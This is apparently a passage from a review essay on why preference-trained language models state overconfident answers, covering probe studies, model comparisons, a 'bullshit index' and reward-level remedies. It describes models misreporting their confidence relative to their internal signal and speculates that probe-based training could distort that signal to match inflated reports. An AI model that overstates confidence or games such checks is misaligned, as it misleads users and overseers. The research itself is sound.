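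*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that instruction tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model imitates example answers, also leads to overconfidence. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), even pretrained models that are calibrated when they answer mathematics questions without reasoning become miscalibrated when they reason first.

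A model can assign an inflated probability to an answer without overestimating its evidence. Pretraining scores each word with the logarithmic penalty, a proper scoring rule, so a model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Later training rewards the answer the model writes. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance and answer B a 30% chance. A model that writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time, while one that always writes A is right 70% of the time. If raters prefer right answers, training pushes the probability of writing A towards 100%, even though the evidence still gives A only a 70% chance.

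*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews a related explanation called "preference collapse", in which training for human preference makes a model neglect alternative answers that might be right. It also cites a 2023 finding that, after such training, a model's verbally stated confidence can be better calibrated than its answer probabilities. Neither stated confidence nor answer probabilities can therefore be assumed to match the model's private confidence.

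Probes that read a model's internal activations suggest that much of the distortion is in the confidence the model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes recovered a well-calibrated estimate from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. Probes also had lower calibration error than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).

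A probe has an unfair advantage in such comparisons, because researchers fit it using the right answers, which also corrects its scale. The fairer test is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, since correcting the scale cannot help a model that says 98% every time. Small models do badly on this test. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work on models with three to nine billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence in over 90% of cases, whether or not they were right. Their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Probes on the same questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60 to 80% of the time.

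In the larger Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence and answer probabilities seem to partly reflect the same internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that activity just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated version of the answer probabilities. These results show a gap between the internal signal and stated confidence, but they don't show that preference training caused it. To show that, researchers would need to run the same probe on one model before and after the training.

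Recent commercial models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, was underconfident on all four question types, and that newer models are not always better calibrated. Modern training therefore doesn't inevitably make models overstate their confidence, though these tests can't show which part of each developer's training made the difference.

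Stated forecasts can also be informative on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

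### Where the comparison with bluffing fails

A model that states more confidence than its internal signal supports resembles the bluffing roofer, who says 95% but knows the odds are lower. In Gemma, at least, the resemblance extends to decisions, since the internal signal affected whether the model answered or abstained. But a bluff is meant to mislead, and the model's stated confidence may simply be unconnected to the signal.

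*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index to distinguish lying from indifference to truth. The index is one minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. A model whose claims always match its estimates scores close to 0, and so does one whose claims consistently contradict them. A model whose claims are unrelated to its estimates scores 1. The paper compares models before and after RLHF and reports evidence consistent with indifference. However, the result depends on how well the measured probability represents the model's estimate, and training can distort that probability too.

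Language models also have different incentives from the roofer, who wins the job by bluffing but may have to come back if the repair fails. A confident chatbot attracts customers for its developer, and El and Zou's trained models would increase a merchant's sales. A wrong answer harms the user or buyer, but that harm doesn't affect the model unless a developer turns it into a training penalty. In the Dawson–de Meza model, high self-belief is informative because it harms the less able more. A weak language model can output "98%" as easily as a strong one, so a user can't judge its ability from its confidence unless someone has compared its statements with its results.

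Trivers's argument for self-deception also fails to carry over, because it assumes that signs of strain can expose a liar, and a model's text contains no such evolved signs. If a phrase did reveal doubt, raters who disliked it would help train it away. Training can therefore make the report convincing without corrupting the internal estimate, which fits the finding that the estimate often remains informative.

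Unlike a homeowner judging a roofer, developers can look inside the model. They could reward it for reports that match a probe's reading of its internal signal. This training might make the reports more honest, or it might alter the signal until the probe agreed with an inflated report, much as Trivers's self-deceiver comes to believe his own claim. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* leaves open whether such training would sharpen or degrade the signal.

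### Remedies within preference training

The most direct remedy is to change what the reward model rewards. Leng and colleagues gave an existing reward model extra training with high and low confidence scores attached to the same answers. It learned to reward high confidence on answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on those they had rejected. Across two models and six question sets, language models trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than those given ordinary preference training and about as accurate. Llama's calibration error on school mathematics problems fell by 0.064, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points.

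Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score *r* with a running average *A*. With stated confidence *s* between 0 and 1, the final reward works out as

*A* + 2*s*(*r* − *A*).

Stated confidence acts like the size of a bet. An answer one point better than average earns two points above average at 100% confidence, one point at 50% and nothing extra at 0%. A worse-than-average answer loses in the same proportions. This method also improved calibration, but its formula is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 55% chance of being one point above average and a 45% chance of being one point below, the expected reward is highest at a stated confidence of 100%. Stronger training on this reward could therefore push stated confidence back to the extremes. Both methods also reward what raters like, so where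 raters prefer a persuasive error, the model learns to be confident in it.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over blunt ones, took the difference between the two averages, and subtracted that component when the model scored an answer. Afterwards, the reward models gave higher scores to blunt wording on questions they could answer correctly and to hedged wording on those they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

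The same approach worked less consistently on labels of low, medium and high confidence. In one reward model, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the full correction reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot trained with the corrected scores is still unknown.

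*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reduced the overconfidence caused by instruction tuning, with negligible loss of accuracy, by training the model to be slightly less than fully certain of each word in the examples. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) replaced the raters' choices with preferences based on the model's own word-by-word confidence. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy, but the method is limited by the quality of the model's initial confidence signal.

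Any remedy that relies on a model's own confidence estimate is limited by how well that estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements on factual questions and finds that confidence signals usually rank a right answer above a wrong one 70 to 85% of the time. With signals of this quality, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.
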